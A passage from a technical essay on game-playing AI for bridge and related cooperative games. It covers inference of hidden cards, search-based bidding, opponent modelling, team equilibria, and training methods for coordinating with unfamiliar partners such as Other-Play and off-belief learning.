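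Neither mistake necessarily causes a shortage of deals. Under the natural model, 24 per cent of random deals survive the opening bid, so the agent gets its 1,000 deals and has no sign that anything is wrong. A shortage occurs when the auction contains calls that are very unlikely under the model. Two calls with a probability of 1 per cent each leave around 10 deals out of 100,000, even if every other call is certain. The shortage is at least a warning that the model may be wrong. Lowering the minimum and using those 10 deals anyway would be a mistake, since they are only the deals that happen to fit the auction under the wrong model.

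Some error is unavoidable even when partner is a copy of the agent. Lockhart and colleagues point out that their agent searches before it calls, while the models that filter its deals are networks without search. Adding search to those models would mean running a search inside every search, which would take far too long.

A slightly wrong model may still be better than none. In *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022), Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues trained networks to predict hidden cards in Hanabi from the games of one agent or of several, and tested them with agents that were not in the training data. One best response (an agent trained to score as highly as possible with a given set of partners) averaged 10.29 points with unfamiliar partners. Searching with beliefs learned from a single agent raised this to 11.32, and searching with beliefs learned from six agents raised it to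 12.01. But another best response, which already used the broader beliefs as an input, fell from 12.36 to 12.03 when it searched with single-agent beliefs. The standard errors are about one point, so the drop may be due to chance.

### What a pass shows

The product of call probabilities should include passes. If a player opens every hand with 12 or more points, a pass as dealer lowers their expected strength from 10 points to 7.6. The player would pass with about 65 per cent of hands, so a single pass is fairly weak evidence, but an auction often contains several passes and they add up.

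Ginsberg describes a similar inference in the play of the cards. Suppose that a defender who holds a certain king would be wrong not to play it 80 per cent of the time. If the defender plays something else, and the king was equally likely to be in either hidden hand, the chance that this defender has it falls from 1/2 to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/6

assuming that the defender doesn't make the mistake.

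The meaning of a pass depends on what else the player could have done. Opener's partner passes a natural one club with a very weak hand, but hardly ever passes a strong one club, which is forcing. If East passes West's one club, the agent can infer that East is weak and that the pair are very probably not playing a strong club.

In Skat, a player who drops out of the bidding shows the highest bid they were willing to make, but a player whose opponents drop out first may have been willing to go much higher. For such a player, Rebstock and colleagues add up the probabilities of every maximum bid consistent with the bidding observed.

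### Psychic bids

Some inferences in card games are certain. For example, a player who fails to follow suit has no cards left in that suit. Edelkamp (2026), in *Inner-Learning*, uses rules of this kind to list the cards that each Skat player cannot hold. Cards are never removed from the list, so an excluded deal stays excluded. The system raised the program's share of wins from 84.65 to 85.84 per cent. But a bridge program should not treat "16+ points" on a convention card as certain, because players may break their own agreements.

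A psychic bid is a deliberate and gross misdescription of a hand, usually a weak hand posing as a strong one. To allow for it, a builder can mix the model with a small probability of any legal call:

π′(a | y, h, s) = (1 − ε) π(a | y, h, s) + ε / n

where n is the number of legal calls and ε might be 0.01. The first player to call has 36 choices, so even the worst hand now has a chance of about 0.0003 of opening one club. In most auctions this hardly matters. After a strong club opening, the chance of fewer than 16 points is only about 0.3 per cent.

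The extra term matters when the calls contradict each other. Suppose that West opens a strong one club, showing at least 16 points, North doubles to show at least 13, and the agent has 15. North and the agent then have at least 28 points between them, which leaves at most 12 for both opponents. No deal fits this auction without the extra term, which lets the agent consider that West has bluffed or that North has made a mistake.

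Discarding deals works badly here even with the extra term. If 10,000 of the 100,000 random deals give North a suitable hand, and the program keeps each with probability 0.0003, about three remain. Weighting works much better, because the same tiny factor applies to all 10,000 deals and cancels out when the program rescales the weights.

Choosing ε takes judgement. Hands with fewer than 16 points are about nine times as common as stronger ones, so a few bluffs can spoil the inference. If players opened a strong one club on 1 per cent of these weaker hands, 8.5 per cent of such openings would be bluffs. *Construction and Elicitation of a Black Box Model* (2020), a study of bidding decisions, notes that extreme deception in auctions is rare because players must be willing to deceive their partner as well as their opponents. The American Contract Bridge League bans psychic openings of strong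 artificial bids, so ε can be lower for a strong club in its events. A builder might also set ε higher for a player who opens third after two passes, when bluffing is more tempting, and lower for the agent's own partner.

### Whether opponents' cards are worth estimating

In *Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks*, Rong and colleagues conclude that much of this work is unnecessary, at least in bidding. They built a network to estimate partner's cards but none for the opponents' cards, reasoning that how the opponents' 26 cards are divided has little effect on the final result.

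They tested this on random deals. They dealt 2,000 pairs of hands to North and East, and for each pair tried 1,000 different hands for South, with West getting the rest. For every deal, they computed the double-dummy number of tricks for each of the four declarers in each of the five denominations (four trump suits and notrump), then took the standard deviation of each number over the 1,000 deals. Next they fixed North's and South's hands and varied the split between East and West. When partner's cards varied, about 90 per cent of the standard deviations were above 1.5 tricks. When only the opponents' cards varied, about 90 per cent were below 1 trick, and half were below 0.75.

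This is good evidence that partner's cards matter more when a pair is looking for its own best contract. But the second part of the experiment assumes that North knows all thirteen of South's cards, which never happens in an auction. An opponent's call is also evidence about partner, since any points in West's hand can't be in South's. Rong and colleagues' formula for partner's hand uses only partner's bids, but their network receives the whole auction and can learn from the opponents' calls as well. If it treats an opponent's strong one club as natural, it will overestimate partner's strength.

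A standard deviation of three-quarters of a trick matters when the contract is close. Four spades scores 420 points with ten tricks and loses 50 with nine, a difference worth 10 IMPs.

The experiment had no auctions, so it didn't test doubles. In the scoring table that Lockhart and colleagues used, doubling four spades gains 50 points if the contract fails by one trick and loses 170 if it makes exactly. A player who expects the contract to fail by one trick at most needs to be about 77 per cent sure of defeating it for doubling to gain points on average. Whether the contract fails depends on the opponents' trumps and on how the other suits are divided between them.

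Sacrifices raise the same problem. A sacrifice is a bid that a pair expects to fail, but at a smaller penalty than the value of the opponents' contract. Losing 300 points in five clubs doubled is better than letting the opponents score 420 in four spades, but one more lost trick makes the penalty 500. The experiment counted the tricks that each side would take as declarer, which is some of the relevant information, but it didn't examine the close decisions in which one trick matters most, or the uneven hands that lead players to sacrifice.

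A more direct test would compare an agent that estimates the opponents' cards with one that doesn't. Rong and colleagues made that comparison only for partner's cards, where the estimates improved results by 1.09 IMPs a deal. Separately estimating the opponents' cards might well add little, because the bidding network already receives their calls and can learn how to respond to them, though it would still have to learn the calls' correct meanings.

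The claim doesn't apply to card play. After the opening lead, declarer's partner puts their hand face up, so all the cards declarer can't see belong to the opponents. *StarAI* (2020), which models how declarer learns from the opening lead, starts by giving each of the opponents' 26 cards an even chance of being in either hand. Using the auction can make this estimate much more accurate. If declarer's side has 22 points and West opened a strong one club, East has at most 2 points, so West must have every missing ace and king. If West's one club was natural, East may have as many as 6 points, enough for an ace or a king.

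Rebstock and colleagues tested the value of this inference in the Skat program Kermit. One version weighted possible deals using only the bids and the soloist's announcement of the game to be played. In games with a trump suit, it outscored a version without inference by 4.65 points a game, and 4.53 of those came from defending. The defenders learned much more from the soloist's bids and announcement than the soloist learned from the defenders' bids. A defender must also infer their partner's cards, so not all of the gain comes from knowing more about an opponent.

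Better inference did not always improve play. A version given the true deal lost to one that only estimated card locations, by 3.25 points a game with a trump suit and by 8.49 in grand games, where only the jacks are trumps. It won by 9.82 in null games, where the soloist tries to lose every trick. Rebstock and colleagues do not settle on a reason, but one possibility is that Kermit evaluates each deal as if every player could see all the cards. A version given the true deal would then give no extra value to a play that works only if an opponent guesses wrong.

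## Choosing a call and agreeing on defences

To choose a bid, an agent must know roughly what the other players hold and predict how they will respond. A mistake in its model of a player can therefore affect the decision twice, once when the agent infers the hidden cards and again when it predicts the rest of the auction.

### Borel search

Early bridge programs looked for the rule in their database that best matched their cards. The world champion Chip Martel told Ginsberg that human experts also start from rules, but settle close decisions by imagining what would happen after each candidate bid. Bridge players call this a Borel simulation, after the first player to describe it. GIB's version has three steps.

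1. Deal a set of sample deals that fit the auction so far.
2. For each candidate call b and each deal d, use the bidding database to continue the auction for all four players, and work out the double-dummy score s(b, d) of the final contract.
3. Choose the call with the highest total, Σ<sub>d</sub> s(b, d).

Suppose partner has bid three spades, inviting the agent to bid four with a suitable hand. The agent deals four sample hands for the other players (a real program would deal many more).

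| Tricks available in spades | Pass | 4 spades |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −50 | −100 |
| 9 | +140 | −50 |
| 10 | +170 | +420 |
| 10 | +170 | +420 |
| **Average** | **+108** | **+173** |

The agent bids four spades. Here the opponents will probably pass whatever the agent does, so the database has little to predict. Earlier in an auction, the database may have to predict several more calls by each player.

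GIB did well in two contests in which programs bid 20 deals that experts had already bid. It finished 2 IMPs above the experts' average in 1998, when the next-best program scored −35, and 9 above it in 2000, when the next-best scored −2. But the standard deviation over 20 deals is about 25 IMPs, and Ginsberg says that GIB was fortunate because its database covered most of the situations. GIB's bidding "deteriorates drastically" in auctions that the database doesn't cover, and opponents with an unfamiliar system will produce many of these.

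### Search with neural networks

Lockhart and colleagues replaced the database with neural networks, a separate one for each player if necessary, so the simulated partner and opponents need not bid like the agent. During training, their program draws each simulated call at random from the network's probabilities, which produces a wider range of auctions than always choosing the most likely call. It considers at most four candidate calls and excludes any that its own network gives a probability below 1 in 10,000.

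GIB's search simply picks the call with the best score. Lockhart and colleagues use the scores to adjust the network's probabilities:

π<sub>new</sub>(a) ∝ π<sub>old</sub>(a) × exp(V(a) / (t√R))

Here V(a) is the total score of call a over R simulated deals, and t controls the size of the adjustment. Say that the network gives one call 90 per cent and another 10 per cent, but the second scores 10 points a deal better in the simulations. In training, R is at most 30 and t is 300, so the odds of the second call rise by a factor of

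exp(10 × √30 / 300) ≈ 1.2

and its probability goes from 10 per cent to about 12. At the table, R is up to 1,000 and t is 100. The factor is then about 24, and the probability rises to 72 per cent.

The small adjustments in training add up because the process repeats. The agent plays deals using the search, a network learns to imitate the agent's choices, and the improved network guides the next round of search. Lockhart and colleagues updated the network about once an hour, after roughly ten million training examples. They stopped after six updates for the agent trained to partner WBridge5 and sixteen for the one trained to partner itself.

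Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, use a similar design in Ataraxos, a program for the board game Stratego. It samples the hidden pieces, plays out the candidate moves, and then makes one more training-style update for the current decision only. Versions of it set new records in Hanabi and beat the best earlier programs at *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game where two players team up against a third.

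### Mistakes that exist only in the model

Searching for the call with the highest predicted score has an obvious danger. If the model of the opponents contains a mistake, the search will tend to find the calls that take advantage of it. Ginsberg's example, mentioned earlier, is a database that recommends a foolish reply whenever somebody bids seven diamonds. Suppose that the opponents have bid four hearts, which will make exactly, and the agent has a weak hand with long diamonds. With invented but legal scores, its choices might look like this:

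| | Pass | 7 diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model: opponents bid seven hearts and fail by three tricks, doubled | −420 | +500 |
| Real opponents: they double seven diamonds, which fails by six | −420 | −1,400 |

The search predicts a gain of 920 points from a bid that loses 980. Ginsberg thinks the problem affects any approximate model of an adversary. A call may score well because the opponents have no good answer to it, or only because the model has failed to find their answer, and it is hard to tell which.

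Smaller errors matter too. If the database's bids are slightly too cautious, each partner will assume the other is being cautious and bid a little more to compensate, so together they will bid too much.

Lockhart and colleagues ran into the same danger when they simulated the opponents with their imitation of WBridge5. As described earlier, the agents learned to beat the imitation but not WBridge5 itself. They did better when the simulated opponents used the agent's own latest network, even though that network was presumably less like WBridge5. The likely reason is that the imitation never changed, so a trick that worked once kept working. Opponents that use the latest network may learn to counter it.

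Search may also improve a bad bidder without making it good. The program by Li and colleagues that kept bidding on to impossible contracts gained at least 3,200 points a deal when it used search against the same bidding rule without search, but it still lost heavily to WBridge5. A builder who compared the two versions only with each other would have been badly misled.

### Safeguards

Ginsberg used three safeguards in GIB, none of which he calls perfect. He used its strange bids to find gaps in the database and filled them by hand, which was slow. GIB also treated a bid as suspect if the simulated opponents were about to do much worse than they would if they could see each other's cards, but a good obstructive bid has the same effect. Finally, GIB had to stay close to the bids its database recommended.

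Another option is to use several models of the opponents. If only one of three models has the seven diamonds fault, the bid averages

(500 − 1,400 − 1,400) / 3 ≈ −767

and the agent passes. A large disagreement between the models is also a useful warning. This works only if the models have different faults, and three networks trained on the same records may well share theirs.

Lockhart and colleagues only loosely limit how far the search can depart from the network. At the table, an average advantage of 50 points over 1,000 simulations multiplies a call's odds by about seven million, which outweighs almost any difference in the probabilities the network assigned. The main safeguard is the shortlist, which excludes calls the network gives a probability below 1 in 10,000. An absurd bid of seven diamonds would probably fall below that threshold.

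They found GIB's safeguards unnecessary, partly because their starting network was better and partly because retraining should remove such faults. If the agent keeps bidding seven diamonds, the training data will contain many examples of it. The search will find better replies for the opponents, the network will learn them, and the agent will stop favouring the bid. Similarly, when both partners use the latest network, they should settle on a sensible level of aggression.

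Retraining has drawbacks when the opponents use a disclosed system. A network that starts by opening a strong one club may open it on different hands after several rounds of retraining, and the agent will then be preparing for a system the opponents don't play. One remedy is to interpret the calls already made with the original model and use the retrained network only to predict later ones, though the retrained network must still use the agreed meanings. Retraining also doesn't fix a frozen model of partner, like the one Lockhart and colleagues used to train their compatible agent. If that model is too cautious, the agent will learn to compensate for caution that the real partner may not have.

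### Agreeing on a defence

Even an agent that interprets an opponent's call correctly and predicts the rest of the auction well needs a reply that its partner will understand. An unfamiliar opposing system often requires new meanings for the partnership's own calls. Both partners have to adopt them at the same time because, as Tian and colleagues pointed out, a change by only one makes results worse.

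Suppose North opens one heart and East bids two notrump. On many convention cards, this is the "unusual notrump", which shows many cards in each of the two lowest unbid suits, here clubs and diamonds. On others, it is natural and shows about 20 points with evenly spread suits. The agent is South, with 11 points, four hearts and two small clubs.

Against the first kind, many partnerships use a defence called Unusual versus Unusual. South will hardly ever want to play in a suit where East has at least five cards, so bids in clubs and diamonds can have other meanings. In the version below, "game" means a contract high enough for the large bonus.

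| South's call | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Double | Able to penalize the opponents in at least one of their suits |
| 3 clubs | Support for hearts, inviting game |
| 3 diamonds | Support for hearts, insisting on game |
| 3 hearts | Support for hearts, 7 to 10 points |
| 3 spades | Long spades, no interest in game |

The agent bids three clubs. North has 14 points, accepts the invitation by bidding four hearts, and the partnership scores 420.

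Now suppose that only the agent has read East's card. North takes two notrump as natural and assumes East has about 20 points. With 14 in North's hand, that leaves 6 for South and West together, so three clubs looks like a weak hand with long clubs. North passes, which would be sound if two notrump were natural. The agent then has to play in three clubs although the opponents hold nine clubs, and it loses 200 points if it wins five tricks.

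The agent could have avoided the risk with a plain raise to three hearts, which North would pass.

| | North knows the defence | North does not |
|---|---|---|
| **3 clubs** | 4 hearts, +420 | 3 clubs, −200 |
| **3 hearts** | 3 hearts, +170 | 3 hearts, +170 |

Compared with three hearts, three clubs gains 6 IMPs if North understands it and loses 9 if not. If r is the probability that North knows the defence, the expected gain is

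6r − 9(1 − r) = 15r − 9

so three clubs is right on this deal only if r is above 0.6. Jumping straight to four hearts would also be safe from misunderstanding, but it would often fail when North has a weaker opening.

Borel search can account for this if the model of partner includes what partner knows about the opponents. North would bid with knowledge of the card and the defence in a fraction r of the simulated deals, and without it in the rest. If the model gives partner all the information the program has, the program will overvalue every artificial reply.

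Both partners can learn what two notrump shows by asking during the auction, but Lockhart and colleagues point out that the rules allow no discussion once the deal is under way, so a pair with no agreed defence cannot arrange one. Even agreeing on a defence by name may not be enough, because pairs play it differently. Some reverse the meanings of three clubs and three diamonds. Others always use three clubs for hearts and three diamonds for spades, so a partner playing that version would take three diamonds as showing spades.

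The defence has to change with the meaning of the opponents' call. If East bids two hearts over one heart, some pairs play it as showing spades and clubs, while others play it as spades and either clubs or diamonds. When East has shown clubs, the opening side can use three clubs as an artificial raise of hearts. When East may have diamonds instead, they may need three clubs as a natural bid. The defence can also depend on the strength the call shows. Some pairs double a strong one notrump to show a single long suit, and partner bids two clubs to find out which, but they double a weak one notrump for penalties. A partner who hasn't noticed that the notrump is weak will bid two clubs and let the opponents escape.

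A partnership cannot prepare a separate defence to every opposing convention, but a general rule can cover many of them. For example, the partners can agree on one set of replies for when the opponents have shown two known suits and another for when only one suit is known. For two programs, the rule can be a function that maps the description of the opponents' call to the meanings of the programs' replies. Both programs need the same function and the same description.

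### A strategy that is safe against everyone

Some of this work might seem unnecessary. If a partnership could find a strategy that guaranteed a good result against any opponents, it would not need to know what their calls mean. Such strategies exist for two-player contests, as noted earlier. von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, introduced a counterpart for a team whose members share a payoff and face a single adversary. Celli and Gatti (2017), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, extended it to games with a sequence of moves, such as card games. For partners with policies π<sub>1</sub> and π<sub>2</sub> and an adversary with policy σ, a team-maxmin equilibrium achieves

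max<sub>π<sub>1</sub>, π<sub>2</sub></sub> min<sub>σ</sub> J(π<sub>1</sub>, π<sub>2</sub>, σ)

where J is the team's average score. The partners choose the pair of policies that does best against its own worst enemy.

This avoids the poor equilibria in which a team can get stuck. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) shows that the worst equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse for the team than the team-maxmin result. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) states that the team-maxmin value is unique and that no equilibrium gives the team more.

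How much a team can guarantee depends on what its members may arrange. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, a set of lecture notes, gives an example with three pennies. The opponent and both partners each secretly choose heads or tails, and the team wins 1 if all three match. If the partners choose heads independently with probabilities x and y, the opponent can hold them to

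min(xy, (1 − x)(1 − y))

which is at most 1/4, when x and y are both 1/2. But if they secretly toss one coin beforehand and both follow it, they always match each other and win half the time. Farina pictures the partners writing several joint plans, sealing them in envelopes and drawing one at random before the game. They needn't even meet, since a shared clock could determine the envelope.

Farina gives bridge as an example of this kind of game, in which partners can plan beforehand but can't talk privately during play. But the envelope protects the team only if the opponents don't know which plan it contains, and Law 40 requires partners to make their understandings available to opponents. An opponent who knew that both partners would choose heads could choose tails every time and hold them to 0. A real partnership may therefore be able to guarantee less than the theory suggests, because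 the theory assumes secret plans.

Even with secret plans, neither side in bridge can guarantee an average above 0 IMPs if both play the same cards over a match, because the other side could then do the same. An equilibrium partnership would be sure only of not losing on average, but it would not need to know whether one club was strong or natural.

Ataraxos gives the objection some practical support, although there is no proof that its training reaches an equilibrium. It beat the Stratego champion Pim Niemeijer with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Ataraxos did not adapt to Niemeijer, although he could study its play between games. Sokota and colleagues trained its network for predicting hidden pieces entirely on its own games, so it had no model of how Niemeijer in particular played. But these results don't show that a fixed policy would work with a stranger, because Stratego has no partners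 and the same program controlled both members of the team in the *dou dizhu* tests.

A team-maxmin guarantee has the same limitation, because a stranger will not be following the other half of the joint plan.

The guarantee is also only a minimum. If the opponent in the penny game discloses a habit of choosing heads 60 per cent of the time, the partners who follow their secret coin still win half the time, but they could win 60 per cent by always choosing heads. In bridge, opponents must disclose their system even when it has no faults, and a partnership that ignores this information gives up whatever it could have gained by preparing for the system.

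### The size of the calculation

Nobody can compute such an equilibrium for bridge. Zhang, Farina and Sandholm (2022), in *Team Belief DAG*, credit Koller and Megiddo with proving in 1992 that the problem is NP-complete for a team against one player. Researchers know of no fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most believe none exists. Zhang and colleagues show that the problem is almost certainly even harder for two teams, as in bridge.

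Their own method represents all of a team's possible joint plans as a network of decisions. They tested it on small games, including versions of Kuhn poker in which two players team up against a third. In Kuhn poker, each player holds a single card.

| Cards in the pack | Possible endings | Links in the team's network |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78 | 918 |
| 4 | 312 | 6,711 |
| 6 | 1,560 | 336,944 |
| 8 | 4,368 | 15,564,765 |
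| 12 | 17,160 | Out of memory |

An older method solved the 12-card version in about a second but took hours on some other games. The largest game Zhang and colleagues solved had 775,148 possible endings.

The difficulty comes mainly from what partners don't know about each other's cards. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, show that the number of links is at most

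|H| (b + 1)<sup>k + 1</sup>

where |H| is the number of positions in the game, b is the largest number of choices at any point, and k measures the information that teammates don't share. In the poker games above, k is twice the number of cards, because each of the two partners might hold any card. By the same count, k in bridge would be over a trillion before the first call, since each partner might hold any of 635 billion hands. The formula is an upper limit and better methods may appear, but Carminati and colleagues also prove that, under a standard assumption, no method can remove the dependence on b from this kind of growth.

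Bidding programs therefore have to approximate an equilibrium, and an approximation found by self-play has no proven minimum score. A program may respond poorly to an unfamiliar system because its training never included that system.

### Between safety and exploitation

A restricted Nash response combines the two approaches. The agent plans as if the opponent must follow the model with probability p and may otherwise play anything. Setting p to 0 gives an equilibrium strategy, and setting it to 1 gives the best response to the model.

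Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, tested the idea in Leduc hold'em, a small two-player poker game. With p at 0.5 against one strongly flawed opponent, the agent got 46 per cent of the gain available from a full best response, with only 6 per cent of that response's exploitability (the most an ideal adversary could win from a strategy beyond the value of the game). Responding fully to an incomplete model was much riskier. An agent that did so lost 0.66 chips a hand against one of the opponents it was trying to exploit.

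The agent should plan for both possibilities together. An agent that plans for them separately, then chooses at random between an equilibrium strategy and a full best response, keeps much of the best response's weakness. In Li and Huang's comparison, such a mixture had an exploitability of 2.04, compared with 0.15 for their method. Before the agent uses a new strategy, they also calculate how much it could lose to a perfect adversary, and they reject it if that loss exceeds a set limit. A bad model can then reduce the agent's winnings, but it can't raise the agent's expected loss above the limit.

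That last check is impossible in bridge because it requires a search of the whole game, but a bidding program could still borrow the first part. In some of its simulated deals, the opponents would bid as the model built from their card predicts, and in the rest they would look for the strongest replies. The agent would choose one call for both cases, so a bid like seven diamonds could no longer win just by relying on a foolish reply. The builder would have to test different proportions of the two kinds of deal, and would have no proof of how much the agent could lose.

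## Training for partners the agent has never met

Every method described so far for choosing a call needs a model of the partner. When an agent meets a partner for the first time, it may have no convention card or record of past deals from which to build that model, so training has to prepare it for strangers in general. Most research on this uses Hanabi and much smaller games.

### Why self-play fails

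In self-play, both partners learn from the same games, so a chance habit can become a convention. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happens. Early in training, an agent might by chance give one hint slightly more often when its partner holds a playable card. The partner learns to play a card after that hint, the team scores, and both habits get stronger. The hint need not reveal anything about the card. Another training run, with different chance habits at the start, produces a different convention.

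Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tested how well agents trained with SAD, a strong self-play method for Hanabi, play with unfamiliar partners. Twelve SAD agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with copies of themselves and 2.52 with each other. One agent hinted the fifth colour to make its partner discard their first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play their second card.

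### Other-Play

Some arbitrary agreements depend on options that differ only in name, such as the colours in Hanabi. Other-Play trains an agent with a copy of itself but shuffles the names, so the two cannot rely on them. Self-play maximizes J(π, π), whereas Other-Play maximizes

J<sub>OP</sub>(π) = (1/|Φ|) Σ<sub>φ</sub> J(π, φ(π))

where Φ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, |Φ| is the number of them, and φ(π) is the policy π after relabelling φ.

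In the lever game, two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they score 1.0 for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. If they choose different levers, they score nothing. The first nine levers are interchangeable, so randomly relabelling them makes a partner who prefers "lever 3" equally likely to pull any of the nine. The tenth lever isn't interchangeable with any other, so relabelling doesn't affect it.

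| Policy | Self-play score | Other-Play score |
|---|---|---|
| Always pull one particular 1.0 lever | 1.0 | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 |
| Always pull the 0.9 lever | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Self-play never ends up at the 0.9 lever, because it is the only lever that a pair who train together should avoid. For strangers it is clearly the best choice, and would be even if it paid only 0.12.

Hanabi's five colours can be relabelled in 120 ways, and Other-Play gives each player a separate random relabelling in every training game. If one player hints red, the other may see a blue hint pointing to blue cards. The hint keeps its literal meaning, but a private rule that red means "discard your first card" stops working. Other-Play raised SAD's cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. When SAD was also trained to predict whether each card was playable, Other-Play raised the score from 17.65 to 22.07.

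Hu and colleagues (2020) also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. If a third mistake ended the game, they kept the points they had. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. The self-play agent was not an especially weak partner, since it averaged 20.99 with agents from other runs of the same program. The difference is large, though people played only 20 games with each agent.

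Other-Play has to be given the relabellings, and it removes only the conventions that depend on them. One of the Hanabi agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours does not remove this convention, and a partner from another training run may not have learned it.

Two policies can both be optimal under Other-Play and still coordinate badly with each other. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) illustrates this with a two-round lever game. In each round, the players choose between two identical levers, gaining 1 if they choose the same one and losing 1 if they don't. Both have to guess in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Either rule earns an average total of 0.5 over the two rounds when both players use it, but a player who repeats and a player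 who switches average −0.5 together.

*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) learns relabellings from play instead of requiring them to be known in advance. The method searches for relabellings that preserve a policy's average score, even if they change the game in other ways, and this improved coordination between agents that had not trained together. But the result depends heavily on which policies the method learns from, and the relabellings must still match actions one to one.

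Exact relabelling helps little in a bridge auction, because the suits rank in a fixed order and so aren't interchangeable. Even if they were, renaming them wouldn't turn a convention that uses two clubs as a question into one that uses it to show clubs.

Cross-play between runs of one program also may not show how well agents from different designers would play together, since two designers would write different programs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this in Yokai, another cooperative game. They made 22 versions of an Other-Play program by changing details such as the network design and the learning schedule, and kept the 11 that learned to play adequately. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. This suggests that Other-Play agents can play well with partners from a different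 version, at least in Yokai. But the designers in this scenario have still agreed to use Other-Play, which a human partner has not done.

### Off-belief learning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, prevent arbitrary agreements from forming without needing a list of relabellings. Their agent interprets earlier moves as if a fixed policy π<sub>0</sub> had made them, but expects everyone to play the new policy π<sub>1</sub> from now on. If h is what a player has seen and d is a possible full state of the game, the player values a situation as

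V(h) = Σ<sub>d</sub> P(d | h, π<sub>0</sub>) V<sub>π<sub>1</sub></sub>(d)

The agent calculates the probabilities of the hidden cards as if the old policy, π<sub>0</sub>, had made the past moves, and assumes that the new policy will make the future ones. Usually π<sub>0</sub> chooses its moves at random. A random player's hint gives no information beyond its literal content, so the agent learns to use only that.

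To enforce this, the training program draws a new hand whenever a player considers playing a card after a hint. It draws from the hands that would be likely if π<sub>0</sub> had made the earlier moves, then trains on what the play would score with that hand instead of the real result. If a hint has started to mean "playable" by accident, the card in the new hand is often unplayable, so training does not reinforce the habit.

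A small game shows how agents trained by self-play can fail with new partners. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can turn on a light without losing points, lose 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game and take 1 point. Bob gains 10 for a correct guess, loses 10 for a wrong one, or can decline to guess and take 0.5. Self-play agents use the light to signal which animal it is. When Hu and colleagues (2021) paired agents from ten training runs, about half the pairs scored +10 and the rest scored −10 because the two agents used opposite codes.

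With off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as if Alice had turned it on at random. Both animals remain equally likely, a guess is worth 0 on average, and Bob declines. Alice can therefore expect 0.5 from using the light, 1 from ending the game and

10 − 5 = 5

from removing the barrier. Agents from every run remove the barrier and score 5 together. An agent trained simply to do well with a random partner would end the game instead, because such a partner might guess wrongly even after seeing the animal.

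The first policy trained this way is the level 1 policy mentioned earlier, and each higher level uses the one below it as π<sub>0</sub>. A level 1 player tends to hint at useful cards, so a level 2 player can infer that a hinted card is probably useful. Conventions return gradually, and every run should develop the same ones. Hu and colleagues (2021) prove that each level has a unique solution in games where players take turns, provided the policy keeps a fixed amount of randomness.

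The levels were tested in two-player Hanabi with several kinds of partner. One unfamiliar partner used number hints to mean "play this", another used colour hints, and a third imitated people.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Number-hint partner | Colour-hint partner | Human imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
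| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scores nearly 21 with no conventions at all, which is a useful reference point for any Hanabi score. It also shows the price of giving them up, about three points compared with the best self-play agents. The higher levels recover most of that among themselves. They do so by developing particular conventions, though, and level 4 does slightly worse than level 2 with the partner who relies on number hints. (Other-Play's 22.81 with that partner flatters it, because the partner was itself an Other-Play agent.)

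Off-belief learning can also discard agreements that partners have only just made. If two players work out during a game that a hint means "save this card", the agent still interprets the hint as if it came from the policy one level below. The method also makes a difference only when there is an earlier move to reinterpret. In the restaurant game both friends choose at once, so off-belief learning is no different from self-play and may settle on either restaurant.

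It would work differently in bridge, because a Hanabi hint always contains some true information, whereas a bridge player may legally make any available call with any hand. A level 1 bidder would learn nothing from partner's calls and would have to bid on its own cards. But it would presumably bid spades mostly with long spades, so level 2 could take a spade bid to show them. Something like natural bidding might emerge this way. Stayman would be less likely to emerge, because level 2 would interpret two clubs as whatever level 1 meant by it, most likely clubs.

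### Training with a population

Population methods instead let each training partner have arbitrary conventions and train the agent as a best response to many partners at once. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, 2021) presents Fictitious Co-Play, a simple way to get varied partners. It trains several agents by self-play and keeps earlier versions of each, so the final agent practises with partners that differ in habits and skill. In a cooking game, people scored more with this agent than with agents trained by self-play or alongside a model that imitates people, and they preferred playing with it.

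Separate runs may still turn out much alike, so other methods reward variety directly. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) rewards the entropy of the population's average policy,

H(π̄) = −Σ<sub>a</sub> π̄(a) log π̄(a)

which is high when the population as a whole spreads its actions widely. TrajeDi, from Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, compares whole sequences of play. It rewards the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which in a game with one move is the entropy of the average policy minus the average entropy of the individual policies. LIPO, from Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, looks at scores instead. Each new policy π<sub>A</sub> maximizes

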